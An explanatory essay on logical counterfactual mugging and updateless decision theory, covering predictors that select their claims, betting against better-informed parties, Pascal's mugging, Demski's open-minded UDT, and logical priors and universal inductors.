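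If the agent doesn't know which program it is in, it has to choose one policy for both. If the two are equally likely, paying is worth 0.5 × $4,950 − 0.5 × $100 = $2,425, so the agent pays, even though it loses $100 when the predictor is the selecting one. If it can tell the programs apart, it can refuse the selecting predictor and still pay the other. Nesov made a similar point in the comments on his original post, saying that you don't commit to giving $100 to anyone who asks, only to giving it in exactly the situation he described.

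CDT and EDT agents are safe from selection for a simpler reason. They refuse to pay any predictor once they know that the digit is even, so they also forgo the $4,950 from a fair one. UDT can do better only if its starting probability for selection is reasonable, and how the agent gets that probability is a separate problem.

### Predictors that seek out payers

So far the predictor has chosen its claim without regard to the agent's policy. But if it can forecast who would pay, it can also use that forecast to decide whom to visit. Suppose it visits only agents with a policy of paying, finds an even digit for each of them, and collects $100 a visit.

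Here, a policy of paying affects how many demands the agent receives, so the agent has to add up its gains and losses over the whole series. Suppose that a payer can expect one fair offer in its lifetime, worth $4,950, and can't tell it apart from the rigged ones. The fair offer covers 49 rigged offers at $100 each, with $50 left over. With a 50th, refusing becomes the better policy. The formula gives the same answer if k is the share of all its offers that the payer expects to lose. With one fair offer and 49 rigged ones, k is 49.5 out of 50, or 99%, just under the limit of 99.01%. With 50 rigged offers, it is 50.5 out of 51, just over the limit. If the predictor in the fair game is only 60% accurate, the fair offer is worth $950 more to a payer than to a refuser and covers nine rigged offers.

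Forty-nine visits is a smaller allowance than it may sound, because this predictor profits from every visit. It has no reason to stop at forty-nine, and it can return to the same agent the next day. The fair predictor has no such incentive to return, because it loses money.

Refusing has a deterrent value here, as it does in the blackmail case that Schwarz objected to, but the agent doesn't have to accept ruin for the sake of it. Refusing saves $100 on the spot and also keeps the predictor away in future, so all three decision theories can agree on it once the agent recognises what it is dealing with. (A predictor can also make the claim itself about whether the agent will pay, which raises different problems.)

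In the thread on *Counterfactual Mugging*, a commenter invented a related being called "No-mega", who never asks for money but predicts whether you would have paid if you had met only Omega and Omega had asked you for $100. No-mega gives you $10,000 if you would have refused and nothing if you would have paid. In the combined case, you meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise meet Omega, who flips a fair coin. Another participant, using a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, calculated that being a payer is better if p is below 9/29, or about 31%. With Nesov's stakes of $10,000 and $100, the condition is (1 − p) × $4,950 > p × $10,000, which holds if p is below about 33.1%.

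No-mega's reward depends on how an agent would treat Omega. Some readers called No-mega irrelevant because you have already met Omega in Nesov's problem, which doesn't answer the challenge to an updateless agent. A better reply in the thread was that meeting Omega is much more likely than meeting Omega while No-mega is also watching. The same commenter added that a reversed No-mega, which pays only those who would pay Omega, is about as likely as the original, so the two roughly cancel.

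A predictor that seeks out payers in this way is harder to offset with an opposite one. The opposite would be a benefactor that seeks out payers and raises only odd digits, which would cost it $10,000 a visit. Such a benefactor is conceivable, but there is an obvious motive for collecting $100 from people and none for giving them $10,000.

### Betting against someone who knows the answer

Selection also affects the ordinary bet, in which you hand over the $100 before you know the digit. That bet is worth (1 − k) × $10,000 − $100, which is positive if k is below 99%. The limit for paying on demand, the policy UDT recommends, was 99.01%. The ordinary bet is therefore about as vulnerable to selection, and CDT and EDT agents can be exploited through it too. The general problem is betting against someone who knows more than you do.

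A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a net loss whatever happens. A well-known argument holds that your degrees of belief should obey the probability axioms because you are otherwise open to a Dutch book. In *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, Armendt (1993) sets up the argument with an opponent who knows what odds the agent will accept but has no information about the world that the agent lacks. The loss therefore comes from the agent's odds alone. Armendt takes it to illustrate an inconsistency in the agent, who puts two different values on the same thing, so that the opponent can sell it at the higher price and buy it back at the lower. The predictor wins because it has computed the digit, so it can win even if the agent has no such inconsistency.

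With mathematical claims this distinction is harder to maintain, because stronger versions of the probability axioms require certainty about every necessary truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains how to exploit an agent that lacks this certainty. If you give a true mathematical claim a probability of one half, you will accept 50 cents in return for promising to pay $1 if the claim is true, so you are bound to lose 50 cents. But your opponent has to know that the claim is true to choose the winning side, and if it chose the other side, you would be certain to gain. The entry adds that if you have no idea whether something is a logical truth, a confidence of one half seems more reasonable than certainty, even though it exposes you to a sure loss. You can also decline to bet. One half may therefore be the right degree of belief about a digit of pi even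 if it is a bad price to offer someone who has calculated that digit.

Sometimes the better-informed party tells you the result before you decide. In *Inadmissible games and counterfactuals*, Schwarz imagines a time traveller who offers you a toss of a fair coin. You win $2 on heads and lose $1 on tails, so the toss would normally be worth 50 cents. But the traveller has seen how all of today's tosses turn out and tells you that every fair coin tossed today will land tails.

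Schwarz shows that several versions of CDT, including those of Gibbard and Harper, Sobel, and Joyce, don't consistently recommend refusing, even though it seems obvious that you should. They value an act by what would happen if you performed it, and the traveller has told you only about tosses that actually take place. If you are sure you won't toss, your toss would have been an ordinary one with an even chance of heads, so on these theories its value is 50 cents and you should toss. As you become surer that you will toss, its value falls towards −$1, and eventually you should refuse. Schwarz sums this up as a recommendation to do whatever you think you won't do.

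EDT uses the probability of tails given that you toss, which is 1, so an EDT agent refuses. According to Schwarz, an agent following David Lewis's version of CDT also refuses. Schwarz concludes that if refusing is clearly right, counterfactuals are sometimes the wrong way to think about one's options. Readers who don't think refusing is clearly right can treat the case as an argument against EDT and Lewis's version of CDT.

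A bet on a digit of pi doesn't have this complication, because the digit is the same whether or not you bet, while a coin has no result until it is tossed. If you believe the predictor when it says the digit is even, none of these theories can recommend a bet on odd. But a predictor that wanted your stake wouldn't tell you the digit, and you would have to judge only from its willingness to bet.

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, analysed what traders should infer from others' willingness to trade. Their traders are risk-averse and have already made every exchange that benefits them all. They then receive private information, and they agree on how information of this kind bears on the things they trade. Suppose it becomes common knowledge that a proposed trade is feasible and acceptable to everyone, so that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone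 knows it, and so on. Milgrom and Stokey prove that every trader is then indifferent between the trade and no trade, and that no trade takes place if the traders are strictly risk-averse. The only remaining motive to trade is the hope of a favourable bet, and the others' willingness to take the other side is evidence to at least one trader that his own side is bad.

They illustrate this with two people who consider a $1 bet on whether a hidden quantity is 1 or 2. The first wins if it is 1 and the second if it is 2. There is also a clue, numbered from 1 to 5, and both people know these probabilities:

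| Clue | Quantity is 1 | Quantity is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The first person can't distinguish clue 1 from clue 2, or 3 from 4. The second can't distinguish 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. The clue is 3. The first person knows that it is 3 or 4, which gives a probability of 0.20/0.30, or two thirds, that the quantity is 1. The second knows that it is 2 or 3 and is equally confident that the quantity is 2, so the two bet if neither thinks further.

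But the second person would refuse at clue 1, which strongly favours the first. So if the first person sees "1 or 2" and the second accepts, the clue must be 2, which favours the second, and the first should refuse. Similarly, the second person should refuse on seeing "4 or 5", because the first would never accept at clue 5, and clue 4 favours the first. So if the first person sees "3 or 4" and the second accepts, the second can't have seen "4 or 5". The clue must be 3, where the two quantities are equally likely. The second person's willingness to bet has therefore lowered the first person's probability from two thirds to one half. If both are even slightly risk-averse, neither will bet.

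Milgrom and Stokey report that Milton Harris called their result the Groucho Marx Theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member. A predictor that knows the digit and wants your money is an extreme case. If it lets you bet on odd, the digit must be even, so you should refuse however large the prize.

The theorem applies to Omega only by analogy. A digit of pi has the same value in every situation that Milgrom and Stokey's traders could consider, so their model can't represent someone who hasn't computed it. They also assume that each party judges the trade acceptable. Nesov's Omega offers a game that it expects to lose, and it would have offered the same game if the digit were odd, so the offer is no evidence that the digit is even. Without the stipulation that Omega would make the offer either way, a trader who hears it should infer that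 the digit is even. An updateless agent can refuse without making that inference, because accepting bets from someone who offers them only when sure of winning was a bad policy from the start.

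## Where do the agent's probabilities come from, and should repeated demands change them?

One half was an easy starting probability for a digit of pi. Other claims have no such obvious starting probability, and the chance that the predictor is selecting claims is even harder to estimate.

### The first digit of an enormous number

Scott Garrabrant, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Demski, devised a case in which one half is the wrong probability. The predictor shows you its source code, which computes the first digit of 2^(2^(2^(2^2))). This number equals 2^65,536 and has 19,729 digits. If the first digit is even, the predictor asks you for $10. If it is odd, the predictor gives you $9 if it works out that you would have paid had the digit been even. You know that the first digit is 2.

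At even odds, this deal would lose you 50 cents on average. Garrabrant still concludes that you should pay, based on a chain of counterfactuals, which are imagined situations where some fact is different.

You first imagine paying, then refusing. The number starts with a 2 either way, so paying costs $10 and gains nothing. Then you imagine that the number starts with an odd digit. The source code seems to show what the predictor would do in that case, but Garrabrant warns against relying on it, since for all you know the predictor wouldn't exist if the digit were odd. You have to work out for yourself what would happen, and if you wouldn't be playing the game, you probably shouldn't pay. This applies to a predictor that selects its claims, because it would have come to you with a different number.

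Suppose you find the predictor in the odd world, running the same code. Now the predictor has to imagine, falsely, that the number starts with an even digit. If its way of imagining an even digit exactly reverses your way of imagining an odd one, it ends up looking at the real world and forecasts your actual choice. So your choice matters in both worlds. If you pay, you lose $10 in the even world and gain $9 in the odd one.

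You still have to decide how much weight to give each world. You can't work this out from inside either world, because each is the true one when viewed from within. Garrabrant's last step is to imagine that you don't know the first digit and ask what probability you would then assign to its being even.

His answer comes from Benford's law, which describes the first digits of numbers in many kinds of data. According to the mathematics magazine Plus, the expected share of numbers that start with the digit n is log10((n + 1)/n). Wohl, in *Benford's Law*, gives this as about 30% for 1, 18% for 2 and 4.6% for 9. He quotes Simon Newcomb, who noticed in 1881 that the first pages of logarithm tables wear out fastest. Each even digit is rarer than the odd digit just below it, so even first digits are in the minority:

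log10(3/2) + log10(5/4) + log10(7/6) + log10(9/8) = 0.3911.

With a 39.11% chance of losing $10 and a 60.89% chance of gaining $9, a policy of paying is worth about $1.57.

A participant in the discussion preferred to stipulate that the agent cares equally about its money in the two worlds. Garrabrant replied that this is fine if the problem includes that stipulation, but that otherwise nobody has explained where the equal weights come from. He meant his example to show that the weights are sometimes unequal.

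### "Why this number?"

Benford's law is about collections of numbers, and the predictor has asked about only one. Garrabrant and colleagues' rule of matching your probability to how often similar claims are true doesn't solve this, because it doesn't settle which claims are similar. The first digits of the first five towers of twos (2, 4, 16, 65,536 and Garrabrant's number) are 2, 4, 1, 6 and 2, so four of the five are even. If you based your probability on those five, you would expect to lose $6.20 by paying.

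A commenter suggested asking why the predictor used this number and what other numbers it might have used. If you knew it would pick a big tower of exponents, Benford's law would apply. If you thought it might have used a digit of pi, you would have to give some weight to a probability of one half. By the break-even formula, paying at these stakes is worthwhile if the chance of losing is below 9/19, or 47.4%. So you should pay unless you are more than about 76% confident that the predictor would have used a digit of pi.

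This replaces a question about mathematics with a question about the predictor's habits, which you can think about without imagining 2 to the power 65,536 starting with a 3. It also accounts for the possibility that the predictor selects its claims. Suppose the predictor might search for numbers with even first digits, and that Benford's law applies if it doesn't. A 13.6% chance that it searches is enough to make paying a loss. The corresponding figure in Nesov's game, where the reward was a hundred times the cost, was 98.0%. Garrabrant's predictor offers less than it demands, so a modest suspicion is a good reason to refuse.

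### Would an updateless agent really pay?

If the predictor's habits matter, the habits of predictors you haven't met might matter too. The previous section mentioned No-mega, which rewards people who would refuse Omega. A later LessWrong post, which spells the name Nomega, uses this being to argue that UDT never recommended paying. According to the post, before you hear of any game, you have as much reason to expect Nomega as Omega. If each has a probability of one half, a payer can expect 0.25 × $10,000 − 0.25 × $100 = $2,475, while a refuser can expect 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000. You later learn that you live in a world with Omega, but under UDT you choose your policy without using that knowledge.

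In the thread *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, someone replied that an agent with a broad range of starting hypotheses would pay because Omega is more likely to exist than its opposite. The original questioner asked why the agent may take into account that it has met Omega but not how the coin landed, and added that if it may consider neither, all that matters is which policy was best before it knew anything about the world.

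In an example from the discussion of the Nomega post, you are 75% confident that you will see a sign offering $5 for pressing a red button, and 25% confident that the sign will offer $5 for pressing a green one. You see the green sign. An updateless agent still gives the red-sign world three times the weight, but what it does on seeing a green sign has no effect in that world, so it presses green, as if it had updated. Similarly, your response to Omega's demand has no effect in a world without such predictors, so you can ignore that world. Your response does affect the world where the coin landed the other way, because Omega bases the reward on it. But Nomega also bases its reward on your response, so meeting Omega isn't enough to dismiss Nomega.

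Solomonoff induction, an idealised method for setting starting probabilities, halves the weight of a hypothesis for every extra bit in the program that describes it. A defender of paying argued that a description of Nomega has to include Omega as well as Nomega's interest in it. If this takes 100 extra bits, Nomega gets 2^100 times less weight than Omega. With Nesov's stakes, two extra bits are enough to make paying the better policy.

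This seems a good answer to Nomega, but it is a poor defence against selection. A predictor that looks for an even digit and demands $100 is arguably simpler to describe than Nesov's Omega, because it never forecasts anyone's behaviour or pays anything out. If its description is even six bits shorter, it gets 64 times the weight of the fair predictor. The chance of selection is then 98.5%, and refusing is the better policy.

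Another reply to the Nomega post was that its method would overturn any thought experiment. You could just as easily invent a being that pays $50,000 to people who would pay Omega. On this view, Nesov's problem excludes such beings by stipulation, just as a problem for CDT excludes refrigerators falling from the sky. That is reasonable for comparing decision theories, but an agent that actually meets a predictor can't rule out such beings by stipulation and has to rely on whatever probabilities it has.

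### When the predictor can name any reward

As the previous section showed, a large enough promise makes paying worthwhile unless you are certain that the predictor is selecting its claims. For example, if it demands $100, never errs in its forecasts and promises $1 billion, a one in five million chance that it is fair is enough.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents a case with this structure as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for Pascal's wallet and offers to return tomorrow with double its contents, then with ten times as much. Pascal says there is perhaps one chance in 1,000 that the mugger will keep his word, so the mugger offers 2,000 times as much. Pascal trusts this larger promise much less, because he doubts the mugger has the money. The mugger then claims magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will use them as promised at one in 10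 quadrillion, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected gain is nearly 100 happy days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

Yudkowsky had named the problem two years earlier, in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). His mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you give him five dollars. Solomonoff induction penalises a hypothesis for the length of its description, but a very short description can pick out a number far too long to write down, so Yudkowsky worries that the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. He adds that if the probabilities of opposite scenarios don't cancel exactly, the tiny difference between them will dominate the decision. This undermines the earlier reply that Nomega and its reverse roughly cancel. Rough cancellation is enough for $10,000, but not if the two beings can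 promise anything they like.

Although the predictor is honest by stipulation and Pascal's mugger may be lying, you can doubt that the predictor is fair just as Pascal doubts the mugger, and a larger promise overcomes either doubt. Pascal's mistake was to state a probability before hearing the final offer. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* credits the philosopher Peter Baumann with rejecting that step, and considers how fast trust should then fall as the promised sum grows.

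If the agent's trust falls more slowly than the promised reward rises, the mugger only has to keep raising the offer. If trust falls in exact proportion, raising the offer doesn't help him, because the expected reward is the same at every size. An agent facing our predictor would then pay at every large reward or at none. Trust that falls even faster also defeats the mugger, but *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* favours exact proportion because, with faster-falling trust, the agent's answer can depend on how the mugger divides up the deal. The agent might refuse to hand over $20 for one huge reward, yet accept 2,000 separate one-cent deals that add up to the same payment and reward.

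The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason why trust should fall in proportion to the size of a threat or promise that involves many people. If one person can decide the fate of 20 quadrillion others, hardly anyone can be in that position, so your chance of being that person is about one in 20 quadrillion. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that, by the same reasoning, we should begin by thinking it almost impossible for people alive today to do anything about global warming, because a solution would affect so many future people. Hanson's reason also fits a selecting predictor badly, because the predictor promises money only to you. Pascal's own reason, that few people could afford such a sum, fits better but is less convincing when the other party is a being with unknown resources.

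A penalty of this kind can also make an agent impossible to persuade. *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal's Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* discusses a scene where the mugger has given you evidence of his powers and asks again for five dollars to save a googolplex of lives. You tell him the evidence still isn't enough, and with a penalty that large, hardly any evidence could be. An agent that treated fair predictors the same way would turn down a real one even after seeing all the evidence it could ask for.

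Other remedies have problems too. An agent could cap how much it values anything, so that promises beyond the cap have no effect. But an agent that lived long enough might reach the cap and then have no reason to do anything more. An agent could also treat small probabilities as zero. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a hypothetical friend who ignores any chance of one in twenty or less. You roll a twenty-sided die with him, paying him a penny on 1 to 19 and collecting a fortune from him on 20. He thinks he can't lose because he ignores the chance of a 20.

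### The same demand every week

A predictor can also repeat its demand. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski describes an Omega that returns every week, forever, after its first demand to ask for another $100 over the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have given you $10,000 in every week in which it predicted that you would pay.

UDT recommends paying forever. Judged by your starting probabilities, each week is worth as much as the first, so always paying beats always refusing for the same reason that paying once beats refusing once. Demski expects many readers to lose their enthusiasm for paying by the hundredth week. He suggests that anyone still enthusiastic replace the coin with a binary digit of pi and ask whether the other value of the digit still seems just as real.

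Repeated demands about the same digit give you no new evidence about whether the predictor selects its claims. Once you have learned from the first demand that the digit is even, a fair predictor and a selecting one will both return every week. Demands about new digits can give you evidence. Suppose you start out 1% confident that the predictor selects, and it arrives each week with a new digit, which is always even. A fair predictor would produce thirteen even digits in a row only once in 8,192 times. If its forecasts concern what you would do after exactly this run of losses, the best policy is to pay the first thirteen demands and refuse the fourteenth. An updateless agent can adopt that policy at the start. Demski's example has only one coin, so repeated demands don't provide this evidence, and any reason to stop paying there would have to come from something else.

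### Lizard World and learning

Demski's reason is that UDT can fail to learn. Suppose you start out 50% confident that you will find yourself in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updateful decision-making for its own sake, and they reward you richly if your policy is to refuse predictors like Omega. If you then find yourself on Earth, UDT still recommends refusing Omega, provided that the lizards' reward is large enough. CDT and EDT agents would disregard that reward once they found themselves on Earth, but an updateless agent keeps taking it into account.

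This is Nomega again, but Demski draws a more general conclusion. People who say that UDT pays Omega assume that nothing else in the agent's starting probabilities interferes. But an agent that has to find out what sort of world it lives in must start with a very broad range of hypotheses, and some of them will contain lizards. A commenter objected that worlds that punish a given behaviour should be as common as worlds that reward it. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem but doubted that everything would cancel.

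He proposes two conditions that a learning agent might meet. Let P0 be the agent's starting probabilities, and Pn what they would become if it updated on everything it had observed by time n. "Learning-UDT" requires that, for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are the best ones according to Pn. This includes P0, so the same decisions must eventually be best according to both the early and late probabilities. That never happens with weekly demands on one coin, because paying is always best according to P0, while refusing is always best according to every later Pn, which includes the result of the toss. An agent can meet the condition only if its starting probabilities rule out such endless demands.

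"Eventual Learning" is easier to meet. At time t the agent follows UDT with the probabilities Pf(t), where f(t) can lag behind t but must grow without limit. For example, the agent might always use its beliefs from 100 weeks earlier. It would pay for the first 100 weeks after a coin toss and then stop, because those beliefs would then include the result. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, the agent could go on paying, because each result would be too recent to be included in those beliefs. It would still learn about the predictor, so if every new coin went against it, it would eventually act on that pattern.

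Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that learning, which people take for granted when they apply UDT to a problem, can conflict with UDT. He doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning, and he leaves open whether some broad set of starting probabilities would let an agent both follow ordinary UDT and learn.

### Bargaining between possibilities

A different approach, which Demski credits to Garrabrant and to a writer called Diffractor, treats the agent's hypotheses as parties that bargain over its policy. The two outcomes of a coin flip then needn't get equal weight, and the bargain can depend on how much one side has already given up.

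In Demski's illustration, Omega makes five demands of $100, all on one coin, to an agent with $500. The agent chooses the policy that maximises the product of its final wealth in the two outcomes, as in one standard solution to bargaining problems.

| Demands paid | Wealth if the coin favours you | Wealth if it goes against you | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
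| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice. If it maximised expected value, it would pay all five times and have nothing left if the coin went against it. The product rule also gives some protection against extravagant promises, because no reward, however large, can make the agent give up its last dollar.

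But Demski admits that the bargain is hard to justify, because the side that pays Omega gets nothing in return. He has to imagine that the payments are part of some larger deal between the hypotheses. He also hopes that a fair bargain would give little to Lizard World, because it demands so much from the others. A commenter asked why repetition matters, since a single demand with higher stakes would raise the same question. Repetition doesn't matter in this example, because the agent refuses to pay on account of the total it would lose.

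### Can an agent revise its starting point?

Demski has an imaginary interlocutor defend orthodox UDT by arguing that it sacrifices money on Earth only when it has a good reason to. If the agent stops paying after 100 weeks, it gives up an expected $4,950 for every week after that. Before the toss, it would want to prevent that loss, so it has a motive to rewrite itself as an agent that never stops. If its starting probabilities leave out endless demands and lizards, it is deluding itself unless the world really contains none.

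Demski first answers that nobody had proved that UDT agents keep their own design either; the proof sketches in *Understanding Trust* came later. He also thinks an agent with very broad starting probabilities would probably rewrite itself, because it could see its problem with learning as well as he can.

Demski's main answer is that a reason based on the starting probabilities is only as good as those probabilities. He asks the interlocutor what probabilities to give an AI that will follow UDT on humanity's behalf. The interlocutor wants to use our own, but we don't know exactly what those are. Suppose we have narrowed them down to two candidates, and acting on an even mixture of the two would be a catastrophe by the standards of the right one. We would want the AI to find out which is right and stop giving weight to the other. Demski argues that we are in the same position, since we are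 still working out which starting probabilities to endorse. This makes his version of UDT open-minded. Another commenter recalled that in the original version of the idea, an agent revises its starting point when it becomes aware of new possibilities or reflects on how to set probabilities.

One reader doubted that this calls for any change to UDT. Suppose one envelope holds $100, opening the other costs you $10,000, and a long calculation will reveal which is which. A UDT agent that can do the calculation will do it and open the right envelope, because "calculate first" is already a good policy by its starting probabilities. Demski replied that this works only if each hypothesis gives no weight to what happens in worlds where it is false. He calls hypotheses that do give weight to those worlds "nosy neighbors". For example, a hypothesis that paperclips are valuable might assign value to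 paperclips even in worlds where staples are what matters. The agent then can't do well by every hypothesis just by following each one in the worlds where it is true, and even after learning which one is true, it still has to weigh the others.

Another commenter raised the opposite objection, that no update is safe. They argued that a predictor could punish agents for revising their starting probabilities, so an agent has to choose between learning and keeping the full benefits of being updateless. Demski suggested paying some of the time, which secures part of the benefit and limits the loss if the coin goes the wrong way. The commenter agreed that an agent can do this over many demands, but thought it would still face the same choice each time.

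A comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* proposes that the agent keep its starting probabilities about physics but learn about logic and mathematics. It would then keep paying for Demski's coin but eventually stop paying for the digit of pi. The commenter believes that a formal condition from their own work implies something like Eventual Learning, but has not yet proved it.

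## Should the agent work out the answer before it commits?

An agent that keeps learning mathematics will eventually compute the digit the predictor asks about. If the agent has to bet $100 on the digit, it should clearly compute the digit first. But if the predictor demands $100 because the digit is even, and rewards agents that would pay, computing the digit may turn the agent into one that refuses, and the predictor can foresee that.

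### Computing for a bet but not for a demand

Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, wanted a decision theory that handles both cases. His *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* start from the successor argument, in which an agent that can't compute the digit writes a smarter agent and wants it to pay, although the smarter agent, left to itself, should refuse. Slepnev proposes that the smarter agent leave some calculations undone. It should judge the demand by its creators' logical prior and pay, but if someone offers it a plain bet on the same digit, it should compute the digit.

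A logical prior is hard to define. An agent that gives weight to both "even" and "odd" gives weight to at least one false theory, and anything follows from a contradiction. The workshop first tried to build theories one axiom at a time, checking only that no short proof led to a contradiction. This method could not always continue, because sometimes an axiom and its negation both produce a short contradiction. A second attempt scored complete theories by how likely they were to pass a random consistency check, and used the scores to define what would follow if a statement were true. On that definition, the standard axioms of arithmetic implied both that they are consistent and that they are not.

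The third attempt used the length of proofs. Suppose an agent will refuse to pay. Since "the agent pays" is then false, you can prove that paying would earn it a million dollars. But that proof has to include a simulation of the agent to show that it refuses, whereas a proof that paying costs $100 needs only the rules of the game. So Slepnev imagines drawing proofs at random, with probabilities that depend on length, and discarding the invalid ones. The probability of a given payoff from paying is then the share of proofs with that result among the valid proofs about what paying would yield.

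The method also works inside a false theory, such as the axioms of arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even" when the digit is odd. This theory is inconsistent, but proving the contradiction requires computing the digit, and the method gives little weight to such a long proof. The agent can therefore give some weight to both the even-digit and odd-digit theories and add up the weighted results.

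An agent that weighs the two theories equally will still accept a plain bet on the digit without computing it. Slepnev solved this with an idea from Dai's proposed UDT2, in which the agent chooses the next program to run instead of the next action. For a plain bet, the agent chooses to compute the digit and bet on the result. This program wins in both theories, because in the theory where the digit is even, a short proof shows that the computation returns "even". A blind bet wins in only one. When Omega demands money, the agent chooses to pay, because paying loses $100 in one theory and gains $10,000 in the other, while computing the digit and refusing if it is even gets nothing in either.

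Slepnev claims this result only for a suitable prior, and he doubted that the right decision theory would end up looking like this. The result also depends on the false theory changing the output of every calculation the agent might make. An agent that could trust one calculation to give the true digit, even in a situation Omega was only imagining, could do better.

### Paying only when the digit looks wrong

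In the discussion of Slepnev's notes, someone suggested paying if your calculator contradicts Omega and refusing if it agrees. A real Omega is honest, so the calculator can contradict it only when Omega is working out how you would respond to a false digit. You would therefore pass Omega's test without paying real money.

A May 2018 Alignment Forum post, based on a conversation with Demski, found that an idealised reasoner would adopt this strategy without being told to. The reasoner is a kind of logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from it at bounded risk. This kind, called a universal inductor, learns facts when you condition its probabilities on them, rather than from the stream of proved theorems that an ordinary logical inductor receives. *Universal inductors* had presented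 this approach as a promising route to a version of UDT for mathematical claims.

In the example, Omega asks about a distant binary digit of pi. If the digit is 1, Omega gives you $2, provided you would have paid on a 0. If it is 0, Omega asks you for $1. The inductor has seen a long initial run of digits and has had unlimited time to think, so it is almost certain of the distant digit before it chooses a policy. If the digit is 1, the inductor values a policy of paying at nearly $2, because it hardly expects to see a 0. If the digit is 0, it values the same policy at nearly −$1 and refuses. Over many digits it would earn about $1 a game, compared with 50 cents for an agent that always pays.

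*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* treats the same fact as a defect. A short program can produce the digits of pi, but a string that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it takes a longer description. A powerful universal inductor therefore gives the second string very little weight, even without being given the axioms of arithmetic. Uncertainty about which mathematical theory it is in doesn't create uncertainty about what a particular computation will return. So the inductor can't return to being uncertain about the digit, which Slepnev's logical prior was supposed to allow.

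### When the predictor alters the calculation

The strategy fails against Nesov's Omega, which replaces the agent's calculation of the digit. The altered agent hears that the digit is 0, computes 0, finds nothing wrong and refuses to pay. Omega concludes that the agent wouldn't pay.

The 2018 post argues that no predictor could do this cleanly to a universal inductor. The inductor's prices come from a huge collection of betting strategies, called traders. Some compute pi by well-known methods, and some by methods nobody has invented yet. Others estimate digits by random sampling, work on encrypted data, or report an error if anyone tampers with them. To make them all agree on a false digit, Omega would have to falsify everything connected with that digit, and so on until it had falsified all of mathematics.

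Omega could instead change only the most obvious calculations. Suppose the real digit is 1. In one inductor, most of the money belongs to traders whose methods are too obscure for Omega to find. When Omega tries to imagine that the digit is 0, this inductor still believes the digit is 1, notices the discrepancy and pays, so Omega rewards it. A second inductor relies on traders that Omega can find and alter, so it believes the digit is 0, refuses to pay and gets nothing.

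The post calls this an unfair problem because the reward depends on how an agent thinks rather than what it does. *Understanding Trust* proves that updateless agents keep their own design, but the proofs assume a world that is fair in this sense, so they don't apply to this kind of Omega. An agent that knew Omega's method would want to rewrite itself to pay exactly when its beliefs showed signs of tampering. Even that could fail, because Omega might reason that if the digit were 0, the agent would have found this out before the game and rewritten itself to refuse.

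This is a good reason to doubt that one answer is right for every logical counterfactual mugging. It is a weaker reason to refuse to pay, because a predictor can avoid tampering by forecasting how you would respond to hearing "0".

### What the agent can safely look at

The 2018 post also discusses how much an agent can learn before choosing its policy and still get the reward. Its example uses two bits. The first is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second matches it 75% of the time. Omega plays the $2 and $1 game on the second bit, and you may look at the first bit before you choose.

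If you commit to paying without looking, your expected gain is

0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50.

If you look, and pay on demand only when the first bit is 1, it is

0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625.

Looking at the first bit helps because it lets you avoid a game in which paying loses money on average. When the first bit is 0, the second is probably 0 too, and a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25.

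But the second figure holds only if Omega, when the second bit is 1, works out what you would have done if it had been 0 and leaves the first bit as it really was. If Omega changes the first bit to 0 as well, it finds that you refuse, and you never receive the $2. You still pay $1 in the one case in eight where the first bit is 1 and the second is 0, so you lose 12.5 cents a game on average. Against this Omega you should commit before looking and take the 50 cents.

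The general rule is to learn everything that would stay the same in Omega's imagined case, then choose a policy for the facts that Omega varies. The post proves that learning these fixed facts never lowers the best achievable payoff. This is the usual result that free information can't hurt, applied to policies instead of actions. The proof assumes ordinary probabilities, so it doesn't quite apply to logical inductors. The practice tosses in *Understanding Trust* follow the same rule.

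The post concludes that being updateless about mathematics has more to do with controlling the computation the predictor runs than with caring about impossible worlds. This partly answers the objection that nobody should pay for a world that could never exist, because a policy of paying on a 0 earns real money if the digit is 1. The objection still applies if the digit is 0.

### A deadline for computing

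One comment on the 2018 post objected that a logical inductor can't predict a digit that is too distant to compute efficiently, and that logical counterfactual mugging was always about questions the agent can't settle in advance. This seems right, within limits. The near-certainty applies to an inductor with unlimited time to think. An agent that must choose a policy before it can compute the digit can't know whether the policy will cost it anything.

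Another commenter described a version that involves no tampering. Suppose nobody with 10^5 steps of computation can learn anything about the parity of the 10^10th digit of pi, and anybody with 10^100 steps can compute it. Everyone, including Omega, starts with 10^5 steps and will have 10^100 later. At the start, Omega estimates the probability p that you will pay $1 later if the digit is odd. Later, if the digit is even, Omega gives you $10 with probability p. If it is odd, you choose whether to pay Omega $1.

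If Omega forecasts well, a payer can expect 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50 and a refuser nothing. Omega makes its forecast before anyone knows whether the digit is odd, so it never has to imagine mathematics being different. Paying only when the digit looks wrong earns nothing here, because Omega can work out at the start that if the digit is odd, your own calculation will confirm it and you will refuse.

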